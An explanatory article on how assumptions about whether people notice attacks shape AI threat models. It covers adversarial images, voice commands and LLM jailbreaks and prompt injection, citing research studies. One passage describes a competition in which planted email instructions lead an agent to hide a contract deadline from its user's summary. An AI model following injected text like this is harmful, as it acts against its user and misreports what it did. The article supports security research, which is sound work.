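# How assumptions about attack perceptibility shape AI threat models and defenses

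## Who might notice an attack, and what the attacker must therefore hide

People sometimes cause AI systems to make mistakes on purpose. A pirate may alter a video until a copyright filter no longer recognises it, or a stranger may plant instructions in an email, hoping an AI assistant will obey them. Defenders have to decide in advance what an attack will look like, because that determines what they filter for and what they test. Part of this is an assumption about perceptibility, meaning whether anyone would notice the attack. Researchers who worked on images and sound and the first chatbot researchers made nearly opposite assumptions about this, and many defenses depend on one or the other.

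### The basic terms

A *threat model* is a security researcher's description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A defense carries no guarantee outside its threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one nobody can test whether the defense works. The paper adds that a threat model has to restrict the attacker somehow, because an attacker with unlimited powers could rewrite the AI model's internal parameters, and then no amount of care over inputs would help. The restriction becomes a problem when real attackers aren't bound by it.

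An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in this broad sense. Many papers use it more narrowly, for the result of a *perturbation*, a change to an existing input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a "modified testing sample". An advertisement that a spammer draws from scratch to beat a filter fits the broad definition but not the narrow one, because the spammer had no original to modify.

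In a *jailbreak* of a language model, the user writes an input meant to extract answers that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, somebody else plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, and also use "prompt injection" for instructions that users type themselves.) *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attacker works against, which are the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. This difference affects who might notice the attack. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the attack doesn't need to be hidden from the user.

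An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defense. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be of very little use, following the principle from cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses. Two of the defenses, which only rearrange or mark up the prompt, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% once the attackers tuned their search to the defense.

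### Perceptible to whom

The word *perceptible* needs an observer to complete it. If the observer is a person, it needs viewing conditions as well.

A person who sees the input itself might notice an attack, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that what people notice depends on how long they have and whether they want to find a difference. *IAP* (2025), a paper on adversarial patches (altered regions within an image), reports a study in which 28 participants looked at 20 pairs of images, each with one clean and one altered version, and tried to pick out the altered one. They caught patches from the paper's own method 4.2% of the time and patches from a comparison method 94.5%. All had a background in machine learning, most knew about adversarial examples, and they could compare each altered image with the original. Someone scrolling through a news feed has none of these advantages and might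 miss even the patches that participants almost always caught.

Researchers have also misjudged how noticeable their own attacks are. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing claims of imperceptibility with human raters, gathered more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings of images from "unrestricted" attacks, which do not limit the size of the change. The raters easily told these images from authentic pictures, although earlier papers had described the attacks as imperceptible.

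Other people see only the result. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, may read dozens of documents before it answers, but its user will probably read only the answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition built around this user. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message contains instructions to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user receives an ordinary-looking summary with one item missing. To win, competitors had to make the agent take the harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, they also had to satisfy a judge that scored the agent's final reply on criteria such as whether it revealed the attack.

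The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generation, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because competitors could read the whole preceding conversation, which real attackers seldom can. The set-up matters more for perceptibility than the rates do. The planted text can be as blunt as the attacker likes, as long as the agent follows it and its reply shows no sign of the attack. A log of the agent's actions usually exists, but it is too long and complicated for most users to check.

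The remaining observer is a classifier, which many deployed systems use to check incoming text for signs of injected instructions. To get past it, an attacker needs text that looks normal to the classifier, whatever a human would think. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests such classifiers on pairs of professional emails that differ in a single clause, where one version claims an authorization that the user never gave. One classifier, Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A better classifier of the same kind would not obviously help, because detecting the false claim requires knowing what the user authorized, and that information is not in the email.

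An attack may face several of these observers at once, and they may need to see different things. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its threat model for systems that answer questions about images. The attacker must move the model's response in the desired direction and also make some outside observer misread the exchange. When the aim is to spread a false story, the observer is the user, who should see an ordinary picture. When the aim is to have a shopping assistant recommend a particular watch, the observer is an auditor who may inspect the product photo months later. When the aim is to get forbidden images past a platform's filter, the attacker's audience must instead recognise the forbidden content while the model fails to.

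### Noticeable, suspicious, detectable

People often use "perceptible" for three properties that come apart in practice.

People can notice that an input has been changed without suspecting an attack. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that resemble graffiti. They reasoned that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it, so the stickers would be visible without arousing suspicion. The image classifier mistook the stop sign for a different sign, which the attackers had chosen, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

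An input can be suspicious even if it isn't an altered version of another input. Gilmer and colleagues discuss recordings that sound like garbled noise to people but that a voice assistant interprets as commands. A listener in the room would wonder what the noise was, even though there is no clean original to compare it with.

A program can detect attacks that people cannot. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to an image classifier and trained it to separate genuine images from perturbed ones. The detector worked surprisingly well on perturbations that people could barely see. The paper also describes an attack that fools both the classifier and the detector, along with a training method to counter it, so whether a program can detect an attack depends on the specific program and attacker.

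Defenders will draw bad inferences if they confuse whether a person could notice an attack with whether anything will detect it. A filter may catch a perturbation that people cannot see, and an input that people would find bizarre can go unnoticed if no person is looking.

### Five constraints on the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classified such differences by what an attacker must preserve or conceal to succeed. Their five categories run roughly from the tightest constraint to none.

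| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | No convincing case as of 2018 |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Pirated boxing stream |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Disguise that has to pass security guards |
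| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Stolen phone with face unlock |

The attacker must start from a given input only in the two perturbation rows. In the other three, the attacker picks or invents the input, so there is no original to measure a change against.

The boxing stream shows that a real attacker may not need to adjust pixels carefully. The pirate wants to show a pay-per-view fight to people who have not paid, and has to get past a program that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast and shuts down any that match. The viewers want the stream to stay up, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a thick border or a camera pointed at a television, as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates do all of these things. *The 2023 Video Similarity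 Dataset and Challenge* (2023) observes that people crop and filter videos for artistic reasons as well as to evade moderation, so a crop does not by itself look like an attack.

Recent measurements support the pirates' use of obvious edits. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tests video fingerprints, short codes that a platform computes from a video to recognise copies. A centred crop that kept 90% of the width and height broke the typical match for all four hash-based fingerprints. Subtle pixel changes computed to evade two neural-network fingerprints succeeded against both on all 30 test clips, but the hashes still matched every clip. The pixel test used a lenient matching threshold, which also accepted 3.2% to 6.8% of queries that should have matched nothing, so a stricter platform might have lost some of the hash matches. Some obvious edits also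 failed against some hashes, two of which still recognised all 30 clips at double speed. Even so, a platform that tested its hashes only against the subtle pixel changes would have missed their weakness to cropping.

Spammers have more freedom than someone pirating a boxing match, who has to show that particular fight. They can write or draw anything that gets past the filter, as long as the advertisement is still readable. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example of image spam, which the spammer made from scratch to defeat automatic detection. The recipient may well recognize it as spam at a glance, but the filter has still failed. Human perception doesn't matter for malware, which only has to run and do its damage.

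A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has even less to hide. The thief is alone with the phone, so a mask can look obviously fake without alarming anyone, and the attack doesn't have to preserve any content. The remaining difficulty is making an object that the sensors accept as the owner's face.

A guard near the camera limits which disguises an attacker can use, even if the face-recognition model stays the same. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from an area where cameras check every visitor's face against a list. If guards patrol the entrance, a disguise must fool the cameras and also look like a real, mostly uncovered face. If nobody is watching, it only has to fool the cameras.

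Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker needed to make a change that nobody could detect, and did not find one. They granted that subtlety often helps, since a less visible attack is easier to deny and may stay in use for longer, but an attacker who cannot be subtle will usually succeed with a cruder attack. The most common motivating example at the time was a small alteration to a stop sign that would make self-driving cars crash, and they pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

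Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that seems to depend on the user not noticing it. They alter a photograph so faintly that a user sees nothing wrong, but an AI system identifies a different subject and answers confidently about that subject instead. The user trusts the answer because the photograph looks normal. In hundreds of attacks meant to misidentify people or evade filters on sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six commercial models, using techniques known for about a decade. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack that must also be hidden from users, but its purpose is to get harmless requests blocked. The attacker posts doctored but harmless pictures online, ordinary users share and upload them, and a safety filter wrongly blocks the users' requests. If people could see the tampering, they would stop sharing the pictures.

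Both cases are serious answers to the old complaint that invisible changes serve no real attacker, but they don't quite fit the top row. The attacker chooses the picture, and the user normally has no original to compare it with. The altered version therefore only has to pass for an ordinary photograph, which is closer to the non-suspicious constraint and much easier to meet.

### Two opposite beliefs

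Most work on images and sound has assumed that attacks are too subtle for people to perceive. Researchers wrote this assumption into their threat models as a norm bound, a numerical limit on the size of a perturbation, which is a poor proxy for what people perceive. The assumption persists in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, which takes imperceptibility to mean how hard it is for humans to detect a perturbation and calls it "crucial for practical attacks that must remain unnoticed". Vassilev and colleagues are more careful and write that such attacks *often* remain imperceptible to humans. A defender who assumes attacks are imperceptible trains and tests against tiny changes, and may never test against more visible ones such as cropping.

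In early work on chatbots, defenders came to expect the opposite, that attacks would be conspicuously strange, because automated searches for jailbreaks tended to produce gibberish. A program could then catch an attack by its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. This defense assumes that the observer is a filter and that the attacker cannot write normally. The filter would miss an email in good professional English with one false clause about who authorized what.

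## Small pixel changes to images

The assumption that attacks on images are invisible grew out of research into how neural networks behave. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that image classifiers labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. On 64 images for AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. People could not see the difference, and an image altered to fool one network often fooled others with different designs or training data.

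The finding was striking because the changes were so small. If a network mislabels a picture that people cannot tell from one it labels correctly, it must be relying on something that people don't use. Gilmer and colleagues point out that much of this early research had no security motivation. Researchers looked for the smallest change to learn about networks, and later papers turned this focus on small changes into an assumption about attackers.

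In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead set a limit on the change and looked for the most damaging change within it. Their "fast gradient sign method" calculates whether raising or lowering each value in the image would increase the model's error, then moves every value by the full permitted amount in that direction. In the paper's best-known example, a change of 0.007 per value made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

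Goodfellow and colleagues originally based the limit on the precision of digital images, which has little to do with eyesight. A digital image usually discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so they reasoned that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the same paper let each value change by 0.25, a quarter of the whole range. The precision argument doesn't cover changes that large, and the paper instead justified them on the grounds that each pixel is basically ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. People can see a change of that size, but it doesn't mislead them. So one of the founding papers already used the same kind of limit for two different ideas, that a change is undetectable and that it is harmless.

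Some later papers made invisibility part of the definition of an adversarial image. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) states that images with visible modifications "cannot be considered adversarial in nature". In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues listed well over fifty papers that appeared to share the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly.

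### What a norm bound measures

A *norm* condenses all the changes to an image into one number. Researchers mostly use three. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A norm bound sets a limit on this number, usually written ε.

The choice of norm determines which attacks count as small. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If an attacker changes every number by 8/255, or eight brightness levels, the change has an L∞ size of about 0.03, an L2 size of about 12.2 and the largest possible L0 size, because every pixel has changed. Adding a small black square to the corner of a white image has a tiny L0 size but the largest possible L∞ size.

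With the bound in place, the attacker faces an optimization problem. Given an image x with the correct label y, find the perturbation δ that does the following:

maximize L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is the *loss*, a number that is high when the model is wrong, and p determines the norm. To score a defense, researchers run the attack on a set of test images and count how many the model still gets right.

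The problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that solves it exactly in reasonable time for large networks. Researchers use approximate searches instead, and a weak search makes a defense look stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defenses that turned out to be less robust than originally reported. A warning sign is that a defense seems to do better against an attacker who knows the model's internals than against one who does not. The better-informed attacker could always copy the other one, so this result means that the test attack missed image changes that would have fooled the model.

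### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative weight, so that every change increases the score. If the attacker changes each of n values by ε and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score increases by ε × n × m.

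For the image above, that is 8/255 × 150,528 × m, or about 4,722 times the average weight magnitude. If the attacker instead raised and lowered values at random, most changes would cancel out. With weights of similar magnitude, the score would typically move by about 12 times m, because the total grows with the square root of n rather than with n. Both perturbations have the same size under all three norms, but the first affects the score almost 400 times as much. A higher-resolution image makes this worse, since the attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of values while the L∞ limit stays the same.

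It is less certain that deep networks fail for this reason. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing how a network's output changes along the short path between an image and its adversarial version. If the explanation were right, the network should behave as a single linear function along that path. Instead, the path crossed many linear pieces, and it tended to cross more of them than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic still holds for linear models and shows why small changes can matter when there are very many of them, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

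### Training on the attack

The obvious defense, called *adversarial training*, is to train the model on such images with their correct labels. At each step, the training program perturbs the current images to fool the model in its current state, then adjusts the model to do well on both the originals and the perturbed versions. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two equal weight. On handwritten digits, their model's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on perturbed images and also fell slightly on ordinary ones. When the model was still fooled, however, its confidence in the wrong answer averaged 81.4%.

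Training on random noise gave models little protection against adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained control models on digits with noise of the same maximum size, and these models still made errors on 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial images. The linear example suggests that this is because random changes mostly cancel out, so thousands of noisy training images may not include the particular combination of pixel changes that causes errors.

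The same reasoning shows the weakness of adversarial training. The training program generates only perturbations within the norm bound, so the model isn't rewarded for handling other changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts, which look minor to people.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes an attack that applies one smooth recoloring rule to the whole image, so that, for example, all the reds become a lighter red. People are less likely to notice a uniform change than separate changes to individual pixels, so the attack can change colors more than a pixel-by-pixel bound would allow. Combining recoloring with other attacks reduced one adversarially trained classifier's accuracy on small photographs to 3.6%, and that of a classifier trained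 with TRADES, another well-known defense, to 5.7%.

Gilmer and colleagues made the same point with changes that were easy to see. They tested the best available defense for handwritten digits, which had been trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3 and which nobody had broken within that limit. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defense failed on every image. They also drew one straight line across each digit at a random angle, without any knowledge of the model's internals. It took a median of six tries to make the model err.

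### The argument about the stop sign

These failures would matter less if real attackers made only small changes. Gilmer and colleagues argued that attackers do not limit themselves in this way, and that the research therefore had a weak claim to be about security.

Norm bounds are an unreliable stand-in for what people can see, because they forbid some changes that people miss and permit some that people notice. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most images the change is large in any of these norms. In a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, the same shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. That is the largest possible change in any of these norms, yet the picture still looks the same. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because at any given distance from a photograph, some images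 look almost identical to it and others are obviously altered.

A perfect measure of visibility would not have justified the rules either. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no attacker who needed an undetectable change, so they examined the examples that other papers offered, starting with the stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it down, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of a different sign. Removing the sign works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, some intersections lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers of self-driving cars have to handle all of these cases anyway, so a car's safety cannot depend on reading every sign correctly.

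The other examples had similar problems. One paper proposed a license plate altered so traffic cameras would misread it. But people may review the photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it, so a driver would do better with a spray or a cover that makes the plate unreadable to people as well. Another paper proposed a check that a bank's machine would read as a larger amount. A teller who later looks at the image would see the discrepancy, and ordinary forgery would work better for the criminal.

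The stop-sign argument is strongest for an attacker who wants to cause a crash by any means. It is weaker for one who wants the sign to stay up for weeks and mislead only machines, because someone will soon report a fallen sign. But even this attacker doesn't need an invisible change, only one that nobody bothers to remove. The graffiti-like stickers of Eykholt and colleagues are therefore a more plausible threat than a faint pattern across the whole sign.

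Gilmer and colleagues also objected that many of these defenses make the model worse on ordinary images. An attacker can exploit this by submitting unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. The paper reproduces a comparison in which a defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the expected method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He replied that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, so a predictable flaw that anyone can trigger may be worse than a larger number of scattered mistakes. The two positions differ over how often attackers will appear and what they will try, which are empirical questions about each deployed system.

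### What people see within the bounds

Experiments with people support the complaint about norms. Shifting an image by one pixel can produce a change that is large in norm but hard to see. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the opposite possibility, that a change can be small in norm and still alter what people see. They asked 399 online participants to each label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images that an attack algorithm had altered to fool a classifier, and a third saw images with changes of about the same size that were designed to mislead people as well.

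| Limit on the change | Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4% to 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | Small photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 | Small photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The strongest result came from the digits, which a team member edited by hand, changing as few pixels as possible, until they looked like different digits. Participants then nearly always named a digit other than the original, and they were almost as confident as people who saw unaltered digits. Adversarial training that bounds the number of changed pixels could therefore penalize a model for giving the same answer as people.

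The photographs were only 32 pixels wide and the digits 28, so a few pixels could make a large difference. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is also about three times the 8/255 in the example above. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits may make it impossible to mislead people. They also measured whether people could still name the object, not whether anything looked odd to them. Still, their results show that a change can be small in these norms and clearly perceptible.

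Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked people to rate how closely adversarial images resembled the originals. They report that the usual norms do not correlate with human judgment, and they tested fifteen other measures as alternatives. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) measured when people first notice a difference. It tested several norms, a standard measure of structural similarity and distances computed inside a neural network, and none matched people's answers. The closest was L3, which adversarial example research rarely uses, but even L3 left a lot of variation.

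### Whether people are influenced

Researchers also tended to assume that these perturbations have no effect on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 38 participants. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cut off further visual processing. Participants then pressed a button to say, for example, whether they had seen a cat or a dog. The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once and gave each network an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the human eye does away from the center of gaze. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 brightness levels, which people could see on the screen.

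Any visual noise might make a brief glimpse harder to interpret, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This kept the amount of noise the same but removed nearly all of its effect on networks. The flipped perturbations changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped attacks succeeded on 57% to 89%.

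People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on control images with the perturbation flipped. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 did worse than on the flipped controls. In another test, neither available answer was right. For example, participants had to choose between cat and dog for an airplane that the researchers had perturbed toward "dog". People chose the targeted animal more often than chance would predict, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image. With unlimited time, however, people generally still saw the original object.

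In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit on viewing and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness levels. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of the same photograph side by side and said which looked more like, for instance, a cat. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed one version toward "cat" and gave the other the same perturbation flipped left to right. In another, they perturbed the two versions toward different classes. Each of the three experiments had about 390 participants. People chose the same version as the networks more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation.

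This effect is small, and the task was designed to detect it. Participants could give either answer without mistaking the object for a cat or contradicting what the photograph plainly showed. Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed a different study, which used nonsense images that networks confidently label as objects. About 90% of its participants had agreed with the network more often than chance, but the average participant had chosen the network's label for only about 10% of the images, where chance was 2%. In a new experiment with four possible labels, agreement was 49.8% when the other three were random, but 28.5% when they also suited the image's colors and shapes. Veerabadran and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their participants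 compared two versions of the same photograph, which share the same obvious features.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that somebody could alter a politician's photograph to make them seem less trustworthy. A bias of a few points in a forced choice is a much smaller effect. The more useful lesson for defenders is that an "imperceptible" perturbation, one that a viewer would dismiss as noise, can still slightly affect the viewer's judgment. If people don't spot a change, that does not show it had no effect on them.

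### Why researchers kept the bound

Norm bounds survived despite these problems, partly because they are precise. Two research groups can attack the same model with the same ε and compare the results, whereas "a change that preserves the content" has no agreed test. A bound also removes the need to check labels by hand, because if a change is too small to turn a cat into anything else, the correct label is still "cat". Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the bound as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to training on the metric directly, and they did not seem to carry over.

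Another argument for the bound is that it sets a minimum requirement. An attacker allowed to make visible changes can also make invisible ones, so a model that fails on invisible changes is not secure against that attacker either. This is valid, but it doesn't tell a developer what to work on first, so it supports testing against invisible changes more than optimizing for them. A platform that gives up accuracy on ordinary images to meet the minimum may end up less secure overall if its actual attackers crop images, recolor them or draw lines on them.

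The scientific case for studying small perturbations does not depend on attackers. In a note to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow describes this work as useful basic research into the techniques and shortcomings of deep networks, which may later have security implications. The human experiments, for example, used such perturbations to compare people with networks. Gilmer and colleagues accepted this justification and encouraged researchers to use it openly, but they objected to calling the same work a security improvement without naming a system it would secure.

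Tramèr and colleagues (2019) studied a plausible setting for such attacks, ad blockers that recognize advertisements by their appearance on the page. A website that wants to get an ad past such a blocker usually has to show the ad that the advertiser paid for, so it starts from a given image, as the standard rules assume. It also has a commercial reason to keep the change hard to see, because it wants visitors to see a normal, attractive ad. The website might accept a slightly ugly ad if that were the only way to get it displayed, but ad blocking is still much closer to the standard rules than the stop sign is.

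### Patches and stickers

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can concentrate it in one place. The best-known example is an *adversarial patch* from 2017, a colorful image that makes a classifier label the scene as a toaster. Its designers optimized it to work from several viewpoints, whereas a faint pattern spread over a whole photograph often fails when the viewpoint changes. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the patch looks somewhat like a toaster to people too. In their view, perturbations that have to work across many models or viewpoints sometimes develop features that people recognize.

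Norm bounds describe such attacks badly. A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so an L∞ limit excludes it. Gilmer and colleagues remark that the stickers on the stop sign could be called "small" only by the number of pixels changed, which is what L0 measures. But that number doesn't determine whether a passer-by would take the result for graffiti, an advertisement or sabotage. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* lists stickers, 3D-printed objects and specially made eyeglasses among the attacks that are difficult even to specify mathematically.

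In 2016, researchers designed eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else. Gilmer and colleagues think that an attacker would prefer a realistic mask, because the glasses won't help if a guard compares the visitor with the photograph that the system returns. With or without a guard, the attacker doesn't care how much the pixels differ from those in a picture of their bare face.

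Some large changes are hard to notice even though no norm bound would allow them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) altered the colors or textures of whole photographs. In an online study with 598 workers, each altered image appeared beside its original for three seconds, and workers had to pick the realistic one. They chose the recolored images 47.6% of the time and the retextured ones 43.3%, where 50% would mean they could not tell the images apart. The raters in *SCOOTER*, by contrast, easily recognized images from unrestricted attacks. The two studies used different methods, so an attack that passes for real in one test may not in another.

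### Defenses against unforeseen changes

If attackers can choose from such a wide range of changes, a defender cannot train on each one separately. One response is to replace the norm with a better measure of what people see, then train against all changes that are small by that measure. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this with LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. The paper tested the idea in a human study of five existing kinds of attack and two new ones, each at three strengths. LPIPS distance corresponded well to how easily people spotted the changes, even though the attacks included pixel noise, warping and recoloring. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), the resulting defense generalized well to attacks that were not used in training.

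However, LPIPS is itself a neural network, so it can be attacked too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* tested such measures on cases where they matched people's choice of which of two images was more similar to a reference. After the researchers added a perturbation that people could not see, the measures often rated the other image as more similar. Gilmer and colleagues had anticipated this in 2018, when they noted that the best available similarity measures relied on the same methods whose robustness researchers wanted to test. An attacker who knows which measure a defender uses can look for changes that it rates wrongly. LPIPS is probably still a better guide than L2 to what people notice, but it does not solve the problem of attackers who adapt.

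Combining several measures may help, but it can also introduce errors. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that a small pixel-by-pixel change on top of a uniform darkening or lightening can produce images that neither kind of change can produce alone, so a defender who allows for both covers more possible attacks. Sharif and colleagues warn that if an image counts as similar whenever it passes any one of several measures, the combined rule also accepts every image that wrongly passes any of them.

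Gilmer and colleagues suggested a more practical test. A developer can collect several families of changes that preserve an image's content, such as crops, lines, blurs and new backgrounds, then train on some and hold back others for testing. The score on the held-out families gives some indication of how the model handles changes it wasn't trained on. It is no guarantee, because an attacker can search for worse cases than those in a fixed test set. But the test would have exposed the failures on rotated images and altered backgrounds.

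### Images given to multimodal models

Research on multimodal models, which take images as well as text, still uses small perturbations but now gives better reasons for keeping them small. Zhang and colleagues and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* both explain who must fail to notice the change and why. Gilmer and colleagues had found this explanation missing in 2018. Zhang and colleagues' attacks worked on commercial models, so developers should not drop small perturbations from their tests just because the original motivation was poor.

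Others have dropped the bound. *Rethinking adversarial examples* (Jabary, 2025), a diploma thesis, surveys the research and concludes that imperceptibility is not enough to characterize real threats. Jabary then covers images with geometric masks, a technique inspired by hCAPTCHA, a service that websites use to tell people from bots. The masks caused errors at rates comparable to those of existing attacks, carried over between models and needed much less computing power. The pattern in such a puzzle doesn't have to be hidden, because the person only has to recognize what is underneath.

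Neither approach covers everything that can go wrong with an image. For example, some images show different content after a system resizes them, so a limit on pixel changes at the original size would not apply to the image the model receives.

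## Hidden commands in sound

Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa act on what their microphones pick up, so anyone who can make a sound near one can try to give it commands. An owner who overhears an ordinary spoken command can cancel it, so researchers looked for commands that a device would obey without its owner noticing. "Without noticing" has meant at least four things in this work: people may hear a noise but no words, a recording with a slight change, a recording whose changes are covered by louder sounds, or nothing at all.

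### Noise that people cannot understand

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks that use voice commands a person near the device may hear clearly but must not understand. A speech recognizer reduces sound to a small set of features and discards the rest, including some of what people use to make out words. The researchers distorted spoken commands to remove much of what the recognizer discards while keeping what it needs.

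The researchers played three commands to two phones from about three meters away, with background noise, and paid online workers to transcribe the same sounds. The phones recognized 95% of the distorted "OK Google" recordings, while workers understood 22%, compared with 89% for normal speech. For "turn on airplane mode", the phones recognized 45% of the distorted recordings and workers understood 24%. The distortion failed to hide "Call 911" from the workers, who understood 94% of the distorted versions and 87% of the normal ones, while the phones recognized only 40% of the distorted versions. The researchers had judged this distorted command unintelligible. They suggest that the phrase may be so common in the United States that their American workers were ready to hear it.

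Listeners' expectations clearly affect whether they understand a hidden command. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) withhold the text of a sample command on the demonstration page for *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, because the audio becomes understandable as soon as people know what it says. A device's owner who uses the same few commands every day might therefore understand more than a stranger.

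Carlini and colleagues did much better when they had full knowledge of the recognizer. CMU Sphinx, an open-source system, recognized one of their commands in 82 of 100 plays from a loudspeaker half a meter away. Workers understood only one of 377 such samples. In another test, the researchers put the noise-like command between two normally spoken phrases, and only 24% of workers tried to transcribe it.

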